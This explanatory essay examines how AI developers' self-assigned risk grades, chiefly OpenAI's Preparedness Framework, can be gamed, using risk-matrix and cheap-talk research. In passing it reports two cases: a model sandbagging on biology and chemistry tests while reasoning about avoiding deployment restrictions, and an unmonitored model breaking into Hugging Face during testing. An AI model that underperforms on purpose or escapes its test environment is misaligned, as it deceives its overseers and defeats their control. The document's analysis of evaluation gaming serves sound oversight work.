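# Categorical risk ratings in AI developer scorecards and how they can be gamed

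## What the published grades are and what they decide

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and publish the results as grades. Each grade is a word such as "medium" or "high", taken from a short list that the company itself wrote. It covers one kind of danger, such as how much the model could help someone with breaking into computer networks or with making a biological weapon. Some companies grade their own safeguards in a similar way.

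The company that builds the model also writes the list of possible grades, runs the tests, chooses the grade and must follow the rules attached to it. An unfavourable grade can delay a release or stop training altogether, which costs money, so the company has a reason to want a favourable one. It can nudge a borderline test result or judgement across the line (boundary gaming). It can change what a grade means from one edition of its rules to the next (redefinition), or keep the text and interpret its consequences differently (reinterpretation). Its standards can also loosen over time, so that the same model gets a better grade than it once would have (rating inflation). All of this can happen without bad faith, because fatigue and pressure to meet a launch date can be enough to cause it.

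A list of this kind is an ordinal scale, a set of categories with an order but no stated distance between them. Critical is worse than high, and high is worse than medium, but nobody has defined whether the step from medium to high is larger or smaller than the step from high to critical, so averaging the grades makes no sense. Each grade has a capability threshold, which is a written description of what a model must be able to do to receive that grade. Two models with the same grade can differ a great deal, since one may have only just met the threshold while the other falls just short of the next one.

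A scorecard is a table of the grades a developer assigns to a model in each risk area. Readers usually find the grades in a system card, a report the developer publishes with the model, along with test results. These reports are long. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, the chapter with the risk grades begins on page 71, after chapters on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), health questions, hallucination and alignment.

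A grade matters because of the rules attached to it, which determine whether the company may release the model, whether it may keep training it, and how tightly it must guard the files that contain it. A developer gains little from getting one grade rather than its neighbour if both carry the same permissions, but it gains a lot if the model's release depends on the difference. The rules therefore need as close a reading as the grades.

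### OpenAI's first scale

OpenAI set out such rules in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023. The framework concerned catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. It covered four areas: cybersecurity; persuasion; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and do AI research. OpenAI graded each area separately as low, medium, high or critical, and a rise in any one area was enough to trigger its rules. It admitted that its estimates of where to set the thresholds between grades were speculative.

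The cybersecurity ladder, in paraphrase, ran as follows.

| Grade | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for the line |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with work other than programming, such as translation or sifting confidential material; cannot meaningfully carry out parts of an attack | Such work is a real bottleneck for attackers, but the skills are not very specialised |
| Medium | Makes operators much faster (for example, more than twice as fast) at key tasks such as turning a known flaw into an attack, moving through a network or avoiding detection | Carrying out attacks is a scarce skill that people learn from experience, so speeding up professionals means more or better attacks |
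| High | With tools and no human help, finds valuable flaws in well-defended targets and develops proof-of-concept exploits; or carries out such an operation from start to finish when given a detailed strategy | Exploits of this quality are scarce, and attackers of many skill levels could use them |
| Critical | With tools and no human help, finds and builds working zero-day exploits (attacks on previously unknown flaws) of every severity across all software projects; or devises and executes new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a broad goal alone | A single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own |

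The grades do not all measure the same thing. Medium depends on how much time a human operator saves, while high and critical depend on what the model does alone and how hard the target is. The only number in the definitions is the doubling of speed, which OpenAI offered as an example. The other criteria rely on words like "meaningfully", "high-value" and "hardened", which an evaluator has to interpret before any test result can count for or against a grade.

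Each area then received two grades, one for the model before OpenAI's safeguards (pre-mitigation) and one for the model with them (post-mitigation). For the pre-mitigation grade, OpenAI planned to test the worst case it knew of, including versions of the model fine-tuned (trained further) for the misuse in question. The grade depends on how well testers bring out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation, because a weak attempt makes a strong model look harmless. OpenAI said it would test before, during and after training, whenever effective computing power more than doubled, and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. For the post-mitigation grade, it would run the same tests on the safeguarded model. In the sample scorecard, which used invented results, persuasion and model autonomy fell from medium to low with the safeguards in place, and the other areas were low in both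 grades.

Under the two main rules, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation grade was medium or below in every area, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or below. The deployment rule was stricter because a model graded high is a danger once outsiders can use it, whereas OpenAI treated a critical one as a danger inside the laboratory too. If a model's pre-mitigation grade was high or above, OpenAI also had to harden its security against theft, since a thief can remove the safeguards.

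In an example OpenAI worked through, its internal testing team, the Preparedness team, reports that a newly trained model has a pre-mitigation grade of high for persuasion. The chair of an internal advisory group accepts the evidence, which blocks deployment and triggers the security rule. Staff agree on mitigations, the company's leadership approves the plan, and the board does not overrule it. Repeat tests put the post-mitigation grade at medium, an outside audit confirms the result, and OpenAI deploys the model. OpenAI noted in brackets that the audit assumed it could find qualified and effective auditors.

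The post-mitigation grade, which decided deployment, was supposed to come from re-running the tests. But under a note to the deployment rule, restricting release to trusted parties might also count as an effective mitigation. Such a restriction does not change the model, so re-running the tests could not measure its effect, and the grade had to rest on someone's judgement.

The line between low and medium, meanwhile, decided nothing. A model on either side of it could go on sale and stay in training.

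### The structure since April 2025

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has only two grades, High and Critical. OpenAI said it dropped low and medium because they had played no operational part in its work. That follows from the rules just described, but outsiders can no longer see when a model is approaching High. The graded areas are now biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and put several other abilities, including nuclear and radiological ones, on a research list without grades.

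High now means that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Critical means that a model creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In self-improvement, for instance, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. One way to reach Critical is to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

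The bigger structural change is that OpenAI now grades capability alone and judges safeguards separately. The process has two stages:

1. Staff run automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the advisory group, which can find that the model has crossed the line, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper study such as laboratory trials or expert attempts to misuse the model. The scores inform the finding without settling it, because the group weighs all the available evidence.
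2. For a model over the line, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk.

OpenAI's framework no longer includes a post-mitigation grade. OpenAI called its old practice of re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model flawed. The criticism is reasonable because a model that refuses every test question scores zero, but that score is little evidence of how long the refusals would hold against a determined attacker. The new method assesses something more useful, but its results are less definite, since *Medium* had a written description while "sufficiently" has only illustrative examples of evidence and no fixed bar. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from outside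 the company, judged the new structure more sensible than the old one but objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document is not much of a commitment.

A High rating also triggers different duties in different areas. In biology and chemistry, it requires security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before outside release. In cybersecurity, it requires both of those and, for large-scale use inside OpenAI, safeguards against the model acting against its operators' intentions. In self-improvement, it requires only the security controls. A Critical rating in any of the three areas requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and controls that would meet a Critical standard. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that two models it has already released meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

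A developer can also assign a grade because it cannot rule out that a model has reached it, which is called a precautionary designation. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI used this reasoning about Astra, then an unreleased model, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had run more tests, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model met the threshold. Published wording does not always distinguish a precautionary designation from a confirmed one. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" three models as High in two areas, which could mean either that tests showed the models met the threshold or that tests could not rule it out.

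### The announced rewrite

This structure is due to change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, but gave no date. It decided this because of the evidence about Astra and because another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress.

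The new text had apparently not taken effect three months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still sorts its capability tests into the three areas from April 2025 and uses High and Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document that meets legal requirements in California and the European Union and does not replace the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach.

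One of the new requirements introduced before the rewrite does not depend on the grades. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, one of its existing models. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power this work uses, so a developer can save computing power by judging a model to be less capable than Sol. An honest misjudgement can also leave a capable model unmonitored. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist said nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do.

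### Who assigns the grade

OpenAI handles every stage of the process itself. Under its 2025 rules, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body with members from across the company, reviews the reports, assesses the level of capability and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

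The three formal layers of review are not independent. OpenAI states that its leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and that leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying. Only the board ranks above the people with a product to launch, and its role is oversight. Outside testers take part when OpenAI judges that a release warrants it and when suitable testing is available. They supply evidence but do not assign the grade.

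It is disputed whether the team assigned to the first stage still exists. The 2023 framework made the Preparedness team responsible for testing and for maintaining the scorecard. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

### Other developers' scales

Four other companies have published their own frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. Microsoft's framework is unrelated to the OpenAI document with the same title. The rows for these four companies describe the 2025 versions. Developers revise these texts often, so later versions may differ.

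| Developer | Levels | What the developer grades | Who assigns the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two: High and Critical | Capability, with a separate judgement on safeguards | Leadership, on the advice of an internal group |
| Anthropic | Numbered AI Safety Levels with no fixed top; levels 2 and 3 in use in 2025 | Safeguards, with capability thresholds that trigger each step up | Chief executive and an internal Responsible Scaling Officer |
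| Google DeepMind | No common ladder; usually one or two "Critical Capability Levels" for each risk | Capability | The company, with internal governance bodies approving the response |
| Meta | Three: moderate, high and critical | Risk, judged by how far a model would enable a specific catastrophe | A leadership team, after internal review |
| Microsoft | Four: low, medium, high and critical | Capability, before and after mitigation | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |

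The companies use similar labels for different things. Meta uses "High" for a level of risk, which can fall while the model stays just as capable, for instance because the company has added a safeguard. OpenAI uses "High" for a level of capability, which a safeguard doesn't change. Anthropic's number refers mainly to the protection around a model, so a higher number means both a more dangerous model and stronger defences. Comparing two companies' labels therefore doesn't show which model is safer. In every row, though, the entry in the last column is somebody inside the company.

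Developers can also grade their own processes or safeguards with a maturity self-rating, which is a level on a scale from basic to advanced. Such ratings are older than AI frameworks. Software firms have long used a five-level model that runs from "initial" to "optimizing", and the cybersecurity framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive". OpenAI's requirement that security controls meet a "High standard" resembles a single level of such a scale, with a list of practices that includes layered defences, strict limits on access and regular audits. Developers are tempted to rate their own maturity too high, whereas they would like a low grade for a model's dangers. A test can contradict a low capability grade if the model passes it, but an organisation can often support a maturity level by describing its own procedures, whether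 or not they work.

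## Why coarse categories invite gaming

A developer games a risk grade when it influences the grade without changing the risk the grade represents. For example, a developer that stops testing as soon as it gets a reassuring score may receive a better grade even though its model is just as dangerous. If a developer instead trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, and the refusals hold up against attackers, it has lowered the risk and deserves any better grade that follows.

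Grades can also be wrong, or change, for reasons other than gaming. Noisy tests and poor methods produce honest errors, which fall on both sides of a threshold and don't become more favourable when more money depends on the result. A legitimate revision changes a threshold because the developer has learned something, for instance that a test measured the wrong skill. One way to tell a revision from gaming is to ask whether the developer would have made the same change if it had worsened its own model's grade. Outsiders can seldom answer that, but they can check whether the change came before or after the test results.

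Unconscious optimism is hard to separate from gaming. An evaluator who hopes for a launch may sincerely find an ambiguous result reassuring. The pressure and the direction of the error are the same as in gaming, but the error isn't deliberate. A study of a company's past grades might show that they lean favourable without showing whether optimism or gaming was responsible.

Developers can deliberately game a rating without lying. Car makers score each hazard on its severity, how exposed drivers are to it and how well they can control it, and the total sets a safety level. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that a slightly lower score in a borderline case can bring the level down from D to C, which halves the development effort. Engineers may define exposure either as how often a situation arises or as its share of operating time. Both definitions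 are reasonable but can give different scores, so an engineer can choose the one that gives the lower score without saying anything false. AI evaluators have similar freedom over which tests to run, how many attempts to allow and what counts as a "meaningful" increase in danger.

### The argument in outline

The case against coarse categories runs roughly as follows.

1. A category covers a wide range of risk.
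2. The developer's obligations jump at the edge of the category.
3. The developer supplies the evidence that decides which side of the edge a model falls on.
4. Readers see only the category.
5. So a developer whose model lies just over an edge can gain a lot from a small push, and readers will not notice.

A developer has a motive to game its rating because obligations jump from one category to the next, and it has the opportunity because it controls the evidence. The gaming stays hidden because the categories are wide and readers have a limited view. Each of these four premises is only partly true of AI scorecards.

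### How much a category hides

Most research on the width of categories concerns risk matrices, which are tables that combine ratings for likelihood and severity into a priority level. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can also give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression. The oil-industry journal JPT gives an example in *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, its summary of work by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel. If the top category starts at losses of $20 million, a loss just above that figure gets the same score as one of $50 billion.

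Some matrices put risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells an example from Cox in which one tank leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks arguably get the highest frequency rating, but a one-ounce leak is rated negligible in severity and a ten-pound leak is rated higher. The first is therefore a medium risk and the second a high risk, even though the first tank loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. Cox showed that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe.

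The inversions don't carry over to OpenAI's ratings, because they come from combining two coarse ratings and OpenAI grades each area with a single written description. Range compression does carry over, most of all to Critical, which has no upper limit. OpenAI also made the bottom of the scale coarser when it dropped the low and medium grades in 2025. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, argued that the two grades had helped people compare models by marking points on a scale from no danger to critical.

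Cox's point about ambiguous inputs is the most relevant to gaming. Somebody has to decide which severity category an uncertain outcome belongs to, so two users can give the same risk opposite ratings. A developer can exploit that disagreement because either rating is defensible. According to the summary in JPT, small changes in the category limits can also greatly reorder a list of risks, and there are no well-established rules for choosing those limits.

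Developers have an incentive to game categorical ratings because a small change in assessed risk near the edge of a category can change the rating. Wide categories alone don't create this incentive, and they have the advantage of leaving fewer models near an edge, since the scale has fewer edges.

### The jump at the edge

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which accompanied the 2025 text, describes High and Critical as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments". A small difference in capability around the High threshold can determine whether all of that level's commitments apply to a model or none do.

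An invented example shows the effect of such a jump. Suppose that a model with a danger score of 70 or above gets the stricter grade, and that a model with a lower score gets the milder one, which is worth 8 units to the developer. Suppose also that the effort and risk of lowering a score by *m* points amount to *m*²/2 units. They rise steeply because a small shift may take only a convenient choice of test, whereas a large one needs manipulation that colleagues might expose.

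A developer with a score of 72 must shift it by just over 2 points, which costs about 2 and gains 8. At 73 the cost is about 4.5, still less than the gain. At 74 the cost reaches 8 and cancels the gain, so developers with scores of 74 or higher report honestly. Developers shift every score less than 4 points above the line to just below it. The reported scores therefore cluster just under 70, with none between 70 and 74, a pattern that statisticians call bunching.

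In general the affected range is √(2*G*) points wide, where *G* is the gain from the milder grade. Doubling the gain from 8 to 16 therefore widens the range only from 4 points to about 5.7.

Smaller steps partly solve the problem in this example. The table below compares three ways of arranging the same total obligation of 8, assuming one model at each point of the scale. The last column shows the total value of the obligations that developers escape.

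| Arrangement | Who shifts | Largest shift | Total points shifted | Obligation escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 8 | Models up to 4 points above the line | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Four jumps of 2, ten points apart | Models up to 2 points above any line | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| A steady rise of 0.2 per point over 40 points | Every model on the slope | 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 |

The total amount of shifting is the same in all three cases. As the steps shrink, more developers shift their scores, but each does so by much less. On the steady slope, every developer lowers its score by the same 0.2 points, so a reader could add them back. The damage comes from making a large obligation depend on a small difference in score. A developer could keep its few published categories and still soften the jump by phasing in the duties attached to them.

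The example assumes the developer knows both the score and the threshold exactly. Real capability thresholds are described in words and test results are noisy, so a cautious developer might lower a score well below the threshold, while vague wording makes each reduction easier. The example also assumes the milder grade is always worth having, but developers sometimes seem to prefer the stricter one. OpenAI's precautionary designation of Astra is one case. Another is from November 2026, when OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz gave it credit for admitting the result instead of dodging it.

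Those decisions show that a developer will sometimes accept an unfavourable grade. They are weaker evidence of what happens near a line between grades, because in the example a developer with a score of 80, for whom a ten-point shift would carry a penalty of 50, also reports honestly. OpenAI graded GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released at the same time, below High for self-improvement. We can't tell from the grade alone whether Sol fell short by a little or a lot, and only a narrow miss would have put much pressure on OpenAI's judgement.

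### Who supplies the evidence

Developers choose the tests and run most of them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observed that the 2025 text does not discuss the details of the capability tests, which leaves OpenAI to choose them for each model.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is another source of evidence. It describes an independent assessment of how much the model could help with biological misuse. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It tested several versions of the same underlying model, including one with no biological safeguards.

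An early version of an OpenAI model, tested without the company's external filters, rarely refused requests on a benchmark that asks for help in evading screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. If the new refusals extend to similar requests outside the benchmark, OpenAI lowered the risk rather than gaming the test. If they cover little beyond the benchmark, the score improved much more than safety did. An evaluator would need fresh requests that the developer had not seen to tell which happened, since a perfect score on the same benchmark is consistent with both.

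So outsiders can uncover problems that the developer then has to answer. But OpenAI decided what SecureBio could test and when, and SecureBio had four days to produce its first findings. The premise is therefore true only in a weaker form, that the developer controls most of the evidence and most of the access to the rest.

### What readers see

Readers can sometimes see more than the category. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 has separate sections on the evaluations behind the High and Critical assessments in biology, the Critical assessment in cybersecurity and the High assessment in self-improvement. An expert can read these sections and disagree with the assessments.

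Most people will see the grades somewhere other than the developer's scorecard. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), a one-minute article published the day after the release, put one grade in the headline and the others directly below it. The developer's own rules also tie its duties to the category rather than the underlying scores, so missing a threshold narrowly has the same consequences as missing it by a wide margin, even when the scores are public.

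Readers may also misjudge what a step between categories means. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in the United Kingdom. Participants saw one or two hypothetical flood risks, either in a matrix or in a short text. They answered simple questions, such as which risk was more likely, and harder ones about comparing changes in risk. To answer the harder ones, they had to understand that the categories were not evenly spaced, because each likelihood category stood for chances about five times those of the one before.

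In the first experiment, with 1,426 people, those who saw a standard matrix averaged 6.8 out of 8 on the simple questions but only 7.6 out of 18 on the harder ones. Those who saw only text averaged 7.2 on the harder questions. So people could identify a category fairly well without understanding how far apart the categories were.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, varied the labels. Some participants saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. On the harder questions, the first group averaged 7.6 out of 18 and the second averaged 10.4, by far the largest effect in either experiment. The effect remained large when the researchers excluded questions that participants could answer just by reading the larger numbers.

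The participants were members of the public, most of them new to risk matrices, looking at invented floods, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a regulator reads a system card. The result about labels is still worrying for scorecards, because explaining the spacing in words did not help people as much as building it into the labels, and AI developers do neither. To copy the better labels, developers would first have to decide how much worse Critical is than High. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that a number can also make a guess look precise, but they consider vague language the greater danger. They cite intelligence analysts who interpreted "serious possibility" as odds ranging from 80/20 to 20/80.

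### Why finer grades need not help

A well-known result in economics suggests that replacing a word rating with a score out of 100 might achieve nothing. The result concerns cheap talk, meaning claims that a speaker can make freely and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different interests. It proves that in equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, even if the sender has a very precise measurement and an unlimited vocabulary.

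*Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes by Dean (2017), works through a simple case that fits a developer and its readers. Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and only the developer knows it. Readers want to match their precautions to the true risk, while the developer wants them to believe a figure 0.05 lower. The gap is small because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too, so it wants precautions only slightly lighter than the public would choose.

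At most three different messages are then credible.

| Message | Range of true risk | Width | What readers believe on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Middle | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.87 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

Each cut falls where a developer is indifferent between the messages on either side. If a model's risk is 0.533, exactly at the first cut, its developer would like readers to believe it is 0.483. The low message leads them to believe 0.267, and the middle message leads them to believe 0.70. Both are about 0.217 away from what the developer wants, so it is indifferent between them. With a slightly higher risk it prefers the middle message, and with a slightly lower risk it prefers the low one, so it has no reason to lie.

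The developer always leans towards the lower message. It stays honest at the boundary between two ranges only if the lower message would make readers believe the risk is well below even what the developer wants them to believe. The lower range must therefore be wide, so that its average is far enough below the boundary. Each range must be narrower than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2 here. Four ranges would need widths of 0.55, 0.35, 0.15 and −0.05. Since a width can't be negative, there can be at most three ranges.

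Suppose that the developer announces ten equal grades anyway, and that readers at first believe them. A developer with a risk of 0.52 belongs in the sixth grade, from 0.5 to 0.6, where readers would assume 0.55. It wants them to believe 0.47, which is closer to the 0.45 they would assume for the fifth grade, so it reports the fifth. Every developer in the lower half of a grade above the lowest does the same. Readers eventually learn that the fifth grade contains models from 0.45 to 0.55 and revise their estimate upwards, which gives developers a reason to understate their risk again. Developers can keep using all ten labels, but the labels cannot convey as much information as ten accurate grades would. Dean remarks that the labels themselves mean nothing and that football team names would serve as well.

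In this model, the conflict of interest causes the coarse categories, rather than the reverse. Readers lose precision but are not misled on average, because they know how to interpret each message. Reducing the conflict allows more precision. By the same algebra, a bias of 1% of the scale allows seven credible messages, while a bias of 25% or more allows no information to pass. Sobel and Crawford showed more generally that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences converge, if both sides settle on the most informative equilibrium.

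The model has two important limits. First, it assumes a developer that wants to look slightly safer than it is. A developer that always wanted the lowest possible grade, like the one in the threshold example, would send the lowest message whatever the truth, and readers would learn nothing from it. Second, the model assumes the developer gets its information for free. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) shows that a sender who has to pay for information passes on everything it learns, and that the pattern of widths can reverse. For a developer that wants to look safer, the low grades could then be the precise ones. AI developers are closer to Pei's case because testing an AI model thoroughly is expensive. A developer that would gain nothing from a more precise result may never run the test that could provide it, so readers lose that information before any report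 is written.

### When readers can check the evidence

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum. At the other end is an older approach, due to Grossman and Milgrom, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. The threshold example falls in between, because the developer could misreport, but only at some loss to itself.

Developers find it hard to withhold evidence that readers can verify. Suppose that models' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, every developer has a verifiable measurement of its own model's risk, readers know this, and each developer wants only to look as safe as possible. If nobody publishes, readers assume that each model has the average risk, 0.5. Developers whose models are below 0.5 then publish to avoid looking worse than they are. The remaining models average 0.75, so developers with risks between 0.5 and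 0.75 publish too. This continues until only the developer of the most dangerous model has nothing to gain by publishing.

Finer grades can help when the audience has some information of its own. Harbaugh and To (2018) found in *False Modesty* that full disclosure is then the only equilibrium if the standards are difficult enough or fine enough. If the standards are easy, some or all senders may stay silent, because the weakest of those who qualify gain the most from boasting, so boasting can make a sender look bad. A strong developer would have little reason to display a certificate that almost every model could earn.

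AI test results are only partly verifiable. If a model builds a working attack, anyone with access can repeat the test and confirm the result. A failure proves much less, since weak elicitation can also cause one. A developer can therefore prove that its model is dangerous much more easily than that it is safe. But disclosure by some developers puts pressure on the rest to disclose only when the safer ones can prove that they are safer. A finer scale would be useful for results that outsiders can reproduce, together with a record of the effort that went into them. For a developer's overall impression of the risk, it would mostly add false precision.

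### When coarse grades tell the public more

A certifier that wants the public to be well informed can also choose coarse grades deliberately. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) considers an independent certifier that measures quality perfectly but cannot force firms to take part. Applying takes a firm time and effort. A mediocre firm won't apply if its exact quality will be published, but it may apply for a "pass" that it shares with better firms. Coarse grades therefore give the public less detail about firms that would have applied anyway, but some information about firms that would otherwise have stayed away.

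In their simplest example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a firm's benefit equals the quality the public believes it has, and applying costs 0.4. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms above 0.8 apply. A firm at exactly 0.8 gains nothing by applying, because it would net 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the public assumes firms that stay out have their average quality, which is also 0.4. The public then knows the exact quality of the top fifth but cannot tell the rest apart. With a single pass mark at 0.5, every firm above the mark applies, and the public's average squared error falls from about 0.043 to 0.021. Giving a plain pass between 0.4 and 0.8 and exact scores above that cuts the error further, to about 0.011.

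When applying is cheap, exact scores are more informative than pass-fail grading, but a mixed scheme is slightly more informative than exact scores alone. Harbaugh and Rasmusen proved that the most informative scheme in their model is always either pass-fail or mixed, never exact scores alone.

Real labels fit the theory. Of 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory ones gave fine or exact grades. In the United States, for example, the voluntary Energy Star label certifies only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the product's energy use and expected cost. However, five mandatory labels is a small sample, and governments may have had other reasons for demanding detail.

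This is a good argument for coarse grades where developers can refuse an outside assessment, because requiring exact published scores might deter the developers whose AI systems most need testing. It is a weak defence of the scorecards developers issue now, because they grade themselves, while the model assumes an independent certifier that measures quality without error, so firms cannot game the grade once they apply. The argument also does not apply where assessment is mandatory, since a coarse grade then does not increase participation.

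## Landing on the favourable side of a category boundary

A firm cannot influence its result after applying to a certifier that measures perfectly. AI developers' tests are imperfect, so a result near a category boundary depends partly on the developers' own choices. Boundary gaming means steering a borderline measurement or judgement onto the favourable side, and it works only for models already close to the boundary. Such a model can land on either side for reasons that nobody would call dishonest, but no choice of test will make a model that routinely breaks into well-defended networks look harmless.

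### The levers a developer holds

The developer chooses the tests and how to score them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes two scoring rules for hacking tests. In Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts. On CVE-Bench, a public set of flaws in web applications, OpenAI counts the share of single attempts that succeed. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would score 5% under the second rule but pass 56% of scenarios under the first. Both rules are defensible, since the first measures whether a model can do a task at all and the second measures how reliably it does it.

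Developers also choose how to score refusals. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, against 80% for a consensus of experts, but it beats the experts if refusals count as successes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a refusal can hide an ability. A less careful developer could have reported the 77% figure without saying anything untrue.

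Elicitation can matter even more. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's working memory fills up, the model can condense its work so far and carry on, a process OpenAI calls compaction. In its own hacking tests, OpenAI let the model refill that memory up to ten times. Irregular, an outside security firm, had the same tool but too little time to experiment with it, and found the model about as capable as the older GPT-5 or slightly less so. It solved none of Irregular's six hard challenges, while GPT-5 had solved one. Yet *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 76% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string. The two sets of challenges differ, so elicitation may explain only part of the gap. OpenAI's advisory group still recommended better elicitation in outside testing.

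A model can also deliberately underperform. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions in fields such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it wrote in its reasoning about avoiding deployment restrictions. A developer that does not check for this behaviour gets a more favourable score without doing anything.

Models change during training, so someone has to choose which saved version, or checkpoint, to test. Irregular tested the final version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but a "near-final, representative version" of GPT-5.3-Codex. An earlier checkpoint may lack abilities that the last weeks of training add, and outsiders have to rely on the developer's claim that it is representative.

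Evidence near a category boundary is often inconclusive, and the grade then depends on the burden of proof. If a developer must show that its model is dangerous before applying the stricter grade, an inconclusive result leaves the model with the milder one. Under a precautionary designation, the model gets the stricter grade unless the developer can show that it is safe.

The last way to influence a rating is through expert judgement. OpenAI's advisory group weighs all the evidence, so it can correct a misleading score or excuse an unwelcome one. Outsiders cannot replicate the group's discussion as they could a test.

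### How far one lever can move a result

Suppose a model's test scores follow a bell curve centred on its true ability. If that ability is one standard deviation (the typical size of the error) above a category boundary, the model will score below the boundary in 16% of single tests. If the developer runs five independent tests and uses the lowest score, the model stays above the boundary only if all five scores do, which has a probability of 0.84⁵, or about 42%. The model therefore looks safe in the other 58% of cases.

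| True ability | Below the line in a single test | Lowest of five is below | Average of five is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the line | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| One standard deviation above | 16% | 58% | 1.3% |
| Two standard deviations above | 2% | 11% | Almost never |

The developer can have the same chance of a reassuring score without running all five tests and hiding four of them. It can run one, look for a fault in the set-up if the score is alarming, fix the fault and test again. If it stops at the first reassuring score and is willing to go through five rounds, the chance is still 58%. Even if every fault it fixes is real, the process is biased because the developer looks for faults only after an alarming score.

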